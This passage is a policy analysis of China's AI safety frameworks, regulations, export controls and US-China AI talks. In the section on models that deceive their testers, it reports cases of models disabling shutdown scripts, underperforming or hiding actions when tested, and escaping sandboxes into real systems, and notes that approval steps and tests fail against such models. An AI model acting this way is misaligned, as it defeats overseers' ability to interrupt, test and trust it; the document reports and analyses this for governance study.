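Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Version 2.0 warned that these models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". It proposed only to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. The remedy also doesn't address the criminal misuse it warned about, because a criminal could retrain a model that has no flaws.

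Version 3.0 is more specific about why open models are hard to control. TC260 says people may remove, weaken or bypass the models' safety mechanisms, and developers cannot update or repair every copy. Earlier in the same entry, TC260 criticises closed models because their makers design the safety mechanisms alone, the rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users cannot adjust them.

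Each half of the comparison is reasonable, but pairing them also suits China, because the leading American companies mostly sell closed models and Chinese companies mostly publish open ones. The pairing turns a danger of open models into one side of a trade-off. Someone worried mainly about misuse would probably not weigh the two sides equally, since a company can still fix or withdraw a closed model after discovering it is dangerous.

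### Models that deceive their testers

The February 2024 requirements mentioned AI that can deceive people. Seven months later, version 1.0 had entries on fake content and on users who cannot tell they are talking to a machine, but none on AI agents or on models that mislead their developers. According to Geopolitechs, the development of large models into agents was one of the changes that prompted version 2.0. Wen still treats agents as the main new subject of version 3.0, because since late 2025 models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

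TC260 now has an entry for models that depart from expected behaviour. To complete a task, such a model may take permissions and resources without approval, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box describes cases from what the drafters call industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop after a shutdown instruction, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue working.
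- Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- In a third group of cases, models trying to raise their test scores broke out of an isolated environment and intruded into real outside systems.

TC260 named no companies or models. It concluded that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt AI systems and whether safety tests work at all. This is a more serious claim than a warning about future machines that seek power. TC260's remedies rely heavily on testing, but a model that can detect a test may pass it and behave differently afterwards.

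Version 3.0 also describes an agent that breaks the rules while pursuing a legitimate goal and forms the intention to launch a cyberattack that nobody requested. Version 1.0 described only cyberattacks by people using AI.

The section on agents lists four more ordinary weaknesses: stolen or excessive permissions, mistakes in planning, tampered tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. A long appendix explains how to manage agents. According to OhmyNews, its main instructions are that every agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, that a person should approve risky operations, and that, when retiring an agent, the operator should cancel its credentials and clear away its remaining processes. The Korean commentator compares this to personnel management, from hiring to departure.

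Companies can carry out these measures now, and doing so would limit the damage from many accidents. The measures are less suited to the cases in the box, where models disabled the controls they met, because an approval step helps only if the agent complies with it.

TC260's work on agents has also begun to go beyond guidance. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China is drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters would be the world's first.

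### Five levels and three criteria

Version 1.0 called for grading AI systems but did not explain how. It also suggested that developers register systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning ability, which would have singled out the most capable models, but it gave no figure for the threshold.

Version 2.0 introduced a scale of five levels. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists them as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. Three criteria decide the level:

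1. The application scenario, or what people use the system for.
2. The level of intelligence, which includes how much the system can do by itself.
3. The scale of use.

To see how these criteria interact, suppose an electricity company installs a model that answers customers' questions about their bills. The setting is customer service, the model only writes text, and it serves one city. Customers would lose some money and time if it made mistakes, so a grader might rate the risk low or moderate.

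The company then connects the same model to its control room and lets it reroute power whenever a line fails. The number of households has not changed, but the model now operates in critical infrastructure and acts without waiting for approval, so a grade of "considerable" or "major" would be more suitable. If the national grid adopted the system, one error could cut off power to several provinces, and a grader could justify "extremely serious".

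The model is the same at every stage of this example, so the grade applies to the use rather than the model. That makes sense for hospitals, banks and power grids, where the same model can be harmless in one office and dangerous in another. It works less well for a very capable model that a laboratory has not yet released. Such a model has no customers and no application, so it would score low on two of the three criteria, even though some of the escapes in TC260's box happened during testing. Graders could correct this by giving enough weight to the intelligence criterion.

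Sheehan and Singer find the system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expects regulators in each sector to adapt it. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard. The third edition keeps the same three criteria.

### Export controls as a risk of AI

Version 1.0 includes foreign export restrictions in its list of AI risks. Under "risks of supply chain security", TC260 warned that some governments could use export restrictions and other "unilateral coercive measures" to hold back AI development elsewhere. It said these measures could "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain" and cut off chips, software and tools. The entry names no country, but it closely fits the US controls on China's chip supply, which had been in place for almost two years by September 2024.

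The document lists the entry on export restrictions under "AI's inherent safety risks", in the same part of the list as biased algorithms, poisoned training data and models that nobody can explain. The other inherent risks are weaknesses in the technology or its data, whereas export restrictions are another government's decision, and a perfectly designed model would be just as exposed to them.

The remedy in version 1.0 does not quite match the risk of losing access to chips. TC260 told developers to consider supply chain security and to track and repair flaws in hardware and software. This protects against a faulty or sabotaged chip but does not help a company that cannot buy the chip. TC260 also told Chinese developers who provide models abroad to comply with "export control requirements", so its complaint was about other countries' restrictions, not export controls in general.

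Version 3.0 keeps the entry among the inherent risks. Its Chinese text says that individual countries use technological monopoly, export controls and other unilateral coercive measures to build barriers to development and maliciously block the global supply chain. It describes the risk that China's suppliers will cut off chips, software, tools and services as "prominent". The English text of 2024 did not list services. The American licence rule on remote use of chips came two months after Version 3.0, so it cannot have prompted the addition.

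Version 2.0, from 2025, probably also included the entry on foreign export restrictions, which appears in nearly the same form in 2024 and 2026. Sheehan and Singer, SESEC and Geopolitechs do not mention these restrictions when they describe version 2.0, but none of them lists every risk.

The chip controls therefore entered the official definition of AI safety in 2024 and were still part of it in 2026. The entries on loss of control and deception grew over that period while the export entry hardly changed, so the controls did not displace the other risks. Unlike loss of control and deception, the export entry was a response to American policy and has no connection with how AI systems behave. Chen Yixin's September 2026 essay complained about countries that restrict technology, as his government's standards committee had done two years earlier.

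The frameworks' risk categories also bear on what Xi meant by "inherent and secondary risks". Version 1.0 had two categories, inherent risks and risks in application. According to SESEC, version 2.0 added a third, for wider effects on society such as job losses and energy use. In Chinese, the third edition's first and third categories use the same words Xi used in Shanghai, *neisheng* and *yansheng*, so his drafters may well have taken the pair from TC260.

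If they did, the terms do not divide the dangers as neatly as an English reader might expect. Version 3.0 lists both foreign export controls and models that deceive their testers as inherent risks, but it lists AI that escapes human control as a secondary risk. Xi gave no definitions, so we cannot assume he meant everything on TC260's list.

### Do the frameworks show what the state wants?

Sheehan and Singer take version 2.0 seriously as a guide to Chinese policy. They conclude that TC260 wrote it mainly for a domestic audience, because the CAC released it during a cybersecurity week for the Chinese public, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later, and because version 1.0 had already led to work on Chinese standards. They also considered whether it was written mainly to impress foreigners, since it comes with an official English translation and refers to Xi's Global AI Governance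 Initiative.

Version 3.0 had the same domestic launch, but the Foreign Ministry was citing it to reporters within a day. Concordia AI linked it to the coming summit in an issue of AI Safety in China headlined "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump". Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". Version 3.0 supports his point about agreement, since its box on deceptive models would fit in an American laboratory's safety report.

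Agreement among experts is also the main reason to doubt that the frameworks reveal state priorities. Researchers and companies helped write them, and adding a risk to a list doesn't commit the government to act on it. Geopolitechs argues that academic debate on AI governance seems to have limited influence on policy, and that the CAC uses the yearly updates to stay influential without issuing new binding law. Some of the language may also come from abroad. China Daily quotes a scholar named Hong, apparently Hong Yanqing, as saying version 2.0 brought China further into line with international norms.

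TC260's actions after each release support the doubters. Four months after version 1.0, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the framework. The standards it had completed by October 2025 included rules for labelling AI-generated content, which continued the CAC's older work. A week after version 2.0, TC260 issued AI emergency response guidelines that, according to Concordia AI, did not explicitly address frontier risks. Later that year, according to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon.

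By 2026 there were signs that the regulators shared more of the experts' concerns. On 1 September, two weeks before version 3.0 was released, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official speaking for the regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes (closed test environments) and attack real systems outside, Outlook India reports. TC260's box describes the same behaviour. Two CAC bodies also helped to draft version 3.0, which makes it harder to treat as the work of outside scholars.

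The regulators still have too few ways to check for such behaviour. In a state television report that 央广网 published as *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

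Version 3.0 asks developers to check safety during training as well as before release. But it does not give independent evaluators a legal right to continuing access during training, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A company that found its model deceiving evaluators, a problem TC260 describes, could decide for itself whether to let outsiders examine the model.

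## Has the language led to binding rules, and has it ever receded?

TC260's framework does not require outside testing. That would matter less if another Chinese rule required developers to test for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large attacks on infrastructure or loss of control, but few of the many AI rules China has issued since 2022 address these risks.

| Text | Status | Main risks | Duty on frontier developers about catastrophic risk |
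|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI, July 2023 | Binding on service providers | Politically sensitive content | None specific |
| TC260 emergency guidelines, September 2025 | Guidance | Harmful content, data leaks, cyberattacks | None on loss of control |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | Law, addressed to the state | AI risks in general | None |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Binding on companies, universities and institutes | Research ethics | Review before a project starts, with extra review for some high-risk projects |
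| Rule on human-like services, in force July 2026 | Binding on service providers | Harm to users of companion chatbots, above all minors | None |
| Standard on AI agents | Mandatory standard in drafting | Failures and misuse of agents | Undecided |
| Export controls on AI, October 2026 | Draft, with registration already in force | Loss of technology, cyberattacks | Would ban some exports but not development |

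### Rules for services

The interim measures of 2023 were China's first rules for chatbots. They require companies to carry out *anquan* assessments, which mainly serve to keep out politically sensitive content, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. The final text softened the draft by calling for equal emphasis on development and *anquan*. Singer and his co-authors connect this change to the Party's wish to revive the economy after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

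The measures belong to a body of rules that focuses on providers of AI services and exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models, according to Concordia AI's summary of an article in *Science* by Chinese legal scholars and company staff. This leaves a large gap, because the rules do not cover a dangerous model that a laboratory is still training and may never cover one that a company gives away. Although some of its writers work for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which benefit from these exemptions, the article suggests "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because someone might misuse an open model to cause extreme harm.

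One of those writers, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, has spoken openly about how little the state checks frontier AI. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) points to an interview in which she discussed China's approach, which does not require regular red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

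The rule on human-like services, which the CAC and four other agencies issued on 10 April 2026, is much stricter but addresses a different danger. It bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the December 2025 draft covered all human-like AI, whereas the final rule covers only services that offer continuous emotional interaction. Regulators also dropped a requirement for a human to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal, and instead asked companies to intervene as necessary and alert a guardian or emergency contact.

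As with the 2023 measures, the regulators proposed demanding rules and then made them easier for industry to comply with. They kept and added to the duties that protect children, so they are evidently willing to burden companies when they care enough about a harm. They have not yet done the same for models that might copy themselves.

The ethics review measures come closer. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other institutions issued the final version on 2 April 2026. It requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review AI projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit". The final version removed that condition, an unusual case of a Chinese rule becoming stricter after the draft.

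These reviews could catch a dangerous model before anyone trains it, which a rule on services cannot do. Their value depends on details the government has not yet supplied. Two state-linked institutes, one of them CAICT, have announced plans to write standards for how to assess risk and who may serve as a reviewer. A company can run its own committee, so outsiders would review its project only if it fell into the high-risk group.

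### A clause in the Cybersecurity Law

On 28 October 2025 China revised its Cybersecurity Law for the first time since 2017 and added an article on AI. The revision took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Smart AI Trends (2026), an anonymous blog whose writer calls the addition "structural change". That is fair as a description of legal rank, because the article put AI risk into a national statute, which ranks well above the CAC's regulations.

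But the article places duties on the state and no new ones on companies. It commits the government to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethics guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. The drafters put it in a chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity. Concordia AI reads it as a policy signal and notes that it doesn't address even the use of AI for cyberattacks, the danger one would most expect a cybersecurity law to cover.

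### Planning for emergencies

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 gave officials the task of monitoring AI safety. TC260's guidelines of 22 September 2025 explain how companies should respond to harmful content, data incidents and cyberattacks. Companies grade each incident on four levels by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Leaking the personal data of a great many people would count as "major". The guidelines' example of a top-level incident is AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security.

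The company should prepare a response team, hold drills, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, and suspend or retrain the system if an incident occurs. It should also report significant incidents to regulators. Most of these measures come from how China already handles ordinary cybersecurity incidents.

The guidelines do not mention loss of control, although their procedures would partly suit it. A company that has practised suspending a service and calling the regulator is better prepared to handle a misbehaving agent than one that has not. Detection is the weak point, because a company watching for forbidden content or leaked data may not notice a model that is hiding what it can do.

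### Agents

The rules on agents are further from being finished, but they address the danger more directly. In early 2026 the spread of OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent, led several Chinese agencies to issue warnings. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, as AI Safety in China reported, and then published a 90-page study of agents that maps 11 threats.

Most of these threats are ordinary operational ones, such as data leaks and unauthorized tool use. The study also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene in a running system. It proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years, starting with a general framework for agent security. The mandatory standard now being drafted could become China's first binding rule on something close to loss of control if it includes the limits on autonomy. If it covers only permissions and passwords,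 it will just apply ordinary cybersecurity requirements to agents.

### China's own export controls on AI

The most forceful proposal came on 16 October 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or need a licence to export. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that officials had been discussing such limits with AI companies since at least July. It also notes that Washington had cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June.

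The outright bans include one on AI that writes malicious code, adapts to avoid detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists sandbox escape and self-replication among the abilities the ban covers. The ministries proposed measuring such behaviour and attaching a legal consequence to it, whereas a month earlier TC260 had only described it.

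Other AI technologies would need a licence. For large models, the draft covers the weights, source code and architecture of any model that meets at least one of these conditions, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets them out:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

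ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) applied these conditions to existing models, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI. No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that computation. Four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third could cover many more, because the draft does not name a ranking body and counts popularity and training efficiency as well as ability.

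Only some of these controls are about safety. In its public statement, the Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ban on attack tools fits that aim, but the licences for chip designs and for software that links more than 10,000 AI chips do not, since neither is dangerous in itself. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, an opinion article, makes this point and concludes that the order is a tool for leverage framed as a safety measure. ChinaTalk similarly classes the controls on frontier models as intellectual property protection and those on cyber abilities as state security.

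The strongest reason to doubt the safety motive is that the draft export control mostly restricts who possesses the technology. A Chinese company could still build a model that escapes its sandbox and run it in China. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model over the internet, because the ministry does not count such access as an export. Anyone worried about a model's behaviour would want limits on these activities too.

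The draft is also lenient toward open models. Technology that is already public is exempt, so companies have a reason to publish before the rules take effect. Once they do, open-source releases in the licensed group could receive "automatic" approval. Colville thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor such releases, though they would gain the power to delay or block them. An AI Safety in China headline described the controls as "not the end of open weight". A stricter system may still follow. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* suggests that the government may sort open models into risk levels and manage each level differently.

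For now, companies must register transfers of the listed technologies before making them. Comments on the rest of the draft closed on 15 November, and Akin wrote five days later that its scope was still unsettled.

Even so, companies have begun to change their products. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot made similar cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. If the draft caused these decisions, it has done more to limit a dangerous ability than all earlier binding rules.

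It was probably not the only cause. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had reviewed its GLM-5.3 model for security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before releasing the weights in August, two months before the draft. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, which is bad publicity for any developer that wants foreign customers. American companies had also been restricting their most capable cyber models for months.

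### A safety institute that does not test

A country's institutions can show a commitment to AI safety even when its laws don't. Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and a group of Chinese experts wanted China to have a counterpart. They got one in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

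CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and an industrial development centre under MIIT. Singer and colleagues find the centre's inclusion surprising because it had done little international work on AI, and suggest that it may be there to represent development interests.

Several of the people behind the network have worried about catastrophe for years. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told the 2024 World AI Conference that people had found a way to create a far more powerful "new species", and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, chaired the committee that wrote "always under human control" into the 2021 ethical norms. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced CnAISDA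 to the world as China's equivalent of a safety institute.

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. When Singer and colleagues described it in June 2025, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. CnAISDA did not test frontier models, though some of its members did. Its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

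The document that the network presented in Paris has a similar discrepancy. In English, it calls for "early warning thresholds" for any AI that might cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. The Chinese text calls only for early warning (预警) about such systems, without mentioning thresholds. A threshold is a point at which somebody has to act, so the English version is a stronger commitment. Both versions mention existential risk, which is stronger language than any in the government's own proposals to other countries.

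Singer and colleagues conclude that the experts' concern looks genuine, and that the government probably backed them mostly because it wanted a seat in international discussions. They proposed the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of the network's domestic influence. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a state think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction, according to Concordia AI. Hosting the session made CnAISDA more prominent but gave it no authority over companies.

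### What the companies promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers from several countries pledged to set risk thresholds and say what they would do if a model reached them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined in early 2025. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic version published by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that MIIT guides.

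The domestic list matters because it includes companies that stayed out of the Seoul pledge, and because a ministry backs the consortium. A company that ignores a request from a group linked to MIIT may face consequences later, even if no law provides for them. But the commitments are voluntary, and outsiders can judge them only if companies or testers publish their findings.

In 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. CAICT published most of its results without the models' names, however, so customers could not avoid the two high-risk models. For its 2026 round, it invited companies to register for testing and offered them certificates, but a company that expects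 to do badly can choose not to register.

### The AI law that has not arrived

A general AI law could close many of these gaps at once. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but later plans from the National People's Congress were vaguer. By the end of 2025, AI Safety in China judged that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but no longer urgent.

Legal scholars kept writing drafts anyway. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of them, argued in 2025 that the State Council should have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses extreme risks, which implies that no existing law clearly grants this power. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University proposed a much shorter "basic law" of 13 pages, with risk tiers and a list of prohibited uses such as terrorism and mass unlawful surveillance. Its high-risk category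 mainly covers uses that affect people's lives, property or rights, which would leave unreleased frontier models to later regulations.

That same month, two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one saying that conditions were "not ripe" and the other calling such a law "not advisable". According to AI Safety in China, the worry was that a statute would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. In mid-October 2026, the drafts in the news were still ones written by experts.

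The delay to the general AI law is the best single piece of evidence for retreat, because the government announced the law and then made it less of a priority. It is weaker evidence of retreat on catastrophic risk in particular, since a general law would also cover discrimination, copyright and liability, any of which could hold it up. China has meanwhile been adding AI provisions to existing laws, which suggests the government has not lost interest in regulating AI. But if it were alarmed about frontier models, it could have passed a short law on those alone.

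### Growth after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that put China close to the American frontier. DeepSeek's chief executive soon met Li Qiang and Xi Jinping, and the leadership encouraged local governments to use AI, including in critical infrastructure.

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, place this in a longer cycle. When China's leaders feel technologically weak, they loosen control so that companies can grow, and when they feel strong, they tighten it. After ChatGPT they felt weak. DeepSeek restored their confidence, which should have brought tighter control, but the weak economy pushed policy towards looser control. Singer and Sheehan say that technological confidence and the economy had not moved in opposite directions since 2017. If they are right, light regulation in 2025 is poor evidence that officials thought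 AI was safe, because they may have kept it light to support growth.

In August 2025 the State Council issued the AI Plus plan, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy. Smart AI Trends gives its targets as 70% penetration of key industries by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Nothing on the safety side of Chinese policy that year had comparable numerical targets, so it is hard to say when an official has failed to "strengthen risk monitoring".

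Three months later, CAICT proposed in a 58-page report that AI risks be prioritized by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the underlying technology. It gave medium priority to data leaks from customer-service chatbots, because they do limited harm but happen often. It gave medium-to-low priority to loss of control, which it rated as very severe, because it considered it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature.

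The third criterion is odd because immature technology is a good reason to expect a danger later but a poor reason to prepare less, since preparation takes time. CAICT partly allowed for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical readiness. The report also left out biological and chemical weapons, which CAICT's president had earlier called important. CAICT is a think tank under a ministry whose job is to promote industry, so the ranking shows the view of one influential adviser and cannot be taken as the leadership's.

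CAICT's testing programme also appeared to narrow for a time. Its April 2024 benchmark tested models for power-seeking and hostility to humanity, while an update in May 2025 reported only on hallucinations, the false statements that models produce. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* took this as a sign that the scope was shrinking. The newsletter later withdrew that judgement because it had overlooked the tests of coding models. In 2026 CAICT expanded the benchmark to include frontier risks.

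### Was 2025 a retreat?

Official texts mostly discussed AI safety more often and more specifically in 2025, which suggests that official attention had not fallen. The emergency plan and Xi's study session came in the first four months, and TC260's second framework was more exact than its first. In March, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, compared AI to a possible "Pandora's box". The premier's work report that month was an exception, since it is a high-ranking text and did not address AI safety.

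Policy still favoured growth over safety. Development had targets and the personal attention of the top leaders, while the safety measures consisted of a network with no staff, a clause that imposed no duties and guidelines that omitted loss of control. The most detailed warnings tended to come from people outside the leadership. In November an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report on risks to "human survival" that proposed international procedures for halting dangerous experiments. AI Safety in China found that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

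Officials appear to have said more about both AI safety and AI development in 2025, but talk of development grew faster, so safety became a smaller share of what the government wanted from AI. Safety was therefore still on the government's agenda when Chinese models became better at breaking into computers in 2026. By early November 2026, even the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was speeding up safety standards for AI developers, and one of its officials said that China intended to build security measures into the development process.

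## How have the controls affected talks with the United States on AI safety?

American and Chinese officials first met formally to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, nineteen months after the first chip controls, and did not meet again until September 2026. The controls may be one reason they met so rarely. Chinese leaders may have refused to discuss AI safety with a government that was cutting off their supply of chips, or sent delegations mainly to complain about the controls. They may also have said less about AI safety at home to avoid seeming to adopt an American concern.

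Each possibility requires different evidence. Proving a refusal would require an American invitation that Beijing turned down because of the controls. Accounts of the meetings would show whether Chinese officials complained about the controls, and Chinese documents would show whether Beijing stayed silent at home, regardless of what its diplomats were doing.

| Contact | Who took part | Result on AI | Chip controls at the time |
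|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, California | Biden and Xi | Agreement to hold government talks | Wider chip rule published three weeks earlier |
| May 2024, Geneva | Diplomats and White House technology officials | Exchange of views | No new step |
| November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi | Humans to control decisions to use nuclear weapons | New controls about two weeks later |
| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to set up an AI dialogue | H200 sales licensed but not delivered |
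| 20 September 2026, New York | He Lifeng, Scott Bessent, Jamieson Greer | First AI dialogue within the trade talks | No new step |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | Channel for AI incidents; another round in November | No new step |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Human role in military decisions, according to Bessent | Remote-access rule three days earlier |

### From a cold shoulder to Geneva

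The most direct evidence that the controls affected the talks comes from Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the White House's National Security Council. In the ChinaTalk interview *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he recalled that the Biden administration pushed hard to put AI safety on the agenda for Biden and Xi, and that Beijing at first gave it "the cold shoulder". He said Chinese officials felt that the request came amid growing competition over AI, and were unhappy with "export controls and other steps we were taking".

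Beijing later agreed to talk. The two countries' leaders discussed AI, as did Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi. Gewirtz suggests that Beijing shifted because Chinese officials realised other countries were looking to the two strongest AI powers for leadership, and because they saw little downside in talking. He leaves open whether the Americans "wore them down or won them over".

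China agreed to talks while the United States was tightening its chip controls, so looser controls don't explain the decision. Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI on 15 November 2023, two days before the wider chip rule took effect. The timing suggests that anger over chips was not enough to keep China away.

Gewirtz doesn't say when Chinese officials began rebuffing the United States or how long they did so. Relations were poor for other reasons in early 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon over its territory, and Chinese officials were avoiding many kinds of contact with Washington. His account therefore supports the claim that the controls made Beijing more reluctant to talk, but not that they were the main cause.

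The American delegation to the Geneva talks brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, according to Singer (2026) in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. He writes that the Chinese delegation brought foreign policy experts "who were motivated to lift export controls".

China's own account of the meeting partly supports this. The Foreign Ministry reported afterwards that the Chinese delegation had objected firmly to American restrictions on Chinese AI. This confirms that the delegation complained, but not that it had the motive Singer describes, since diplomats often register an objection and then move on to other business. The choice of delegates is also ambiguous, because China had no AI safety institute to send in May 2024 and a foreign ministry will usually put its own people in charge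 of talks with another government.

### The nuclear statement and a two-year gap

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with this agreement, but Singer writes that Geneva "failed to deliver meaningful progress".

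The two assessments measure different things. The nuclear statement was a real agreement between the leaders, but it covered human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American experts had gone to Geneva to discuss what advanced AI models might do. In Lima, the two governments also managed to agree on something narrow without settling the chip dispute. The United States issued new export controls about two weeks later.

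The talks then stopped, and according to AI Safety in China, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. The gap can't be blamed on the controls alone, even though the AI Diffusion Rule came out in January 2025, because Washington did not want to talk for most of that period. Gewirtz says that Vice President J.D. Vance and other senior officials in the new Trump administration openly mocked the idea of AI safety, which made a dialogue impossible because "the United States didn't even want it".

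Neither Gewirtz nor Singer explains why the Biden administration and Beijing never held a second round of talks in the eight months between Geneva and Trump's inauguration. The controls might have been one reason, but Beijing hadn't dropped the subject, since Xi agreed to the nuclear statement during those months.

Some prominent Chinese figures wanted talks to resume before Washington did. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official AI dialogue. The following month, Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Neither was speaking for the government, but well-connected people in China evidently thought they could publicly ask for talks while the chip controls were still in force.

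### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Gewirtz ties the shift in the American position directly to Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find flaws in software persuaded officials that dangerous capabilities were no longer hypothetical. Matt Sheehan, speaking in the same interview just before Trump's visit to Beijing, thought the American side was pushing to put AI on the agenda. He said this was his own reading, not inside information. He had heard conflicting reports of how Chinese officials reacted to Mythos. Some reportedly treated it as one more cyber problem, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk.

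After the visit of 13–15 May, China's Foreign Ministry announced a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to set up a dialogue between the governments. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP (2026) reported that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed the plan the following week. The announcement gave no agenda, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning groups such as criminals and terrorists. Before the summit, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

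China's interest in the summit went well beyond AI. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's main proposal, a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", as an attempt to prolong the trade truce and forestall new tariffs and export controls. On this reading, the controls gave Beijing a reason to talk, because a friendlier relationship might prevent further restrictions.

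Chinese commentators attached conditions to cooperation, as the *People's Daily* did in a commentary that June. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, had set hers out in detail at the time of the summit:

- Exchanges about incidents and testing methods should be mutual. China would not accept being fitted into review or compliance systems that Washington had designed alone.
- The talks should stick to high-risk problems such as cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. Governments should not use AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services.
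- Developing countries should have a part in global rules, so that AI governance does not become a club of a few powers.

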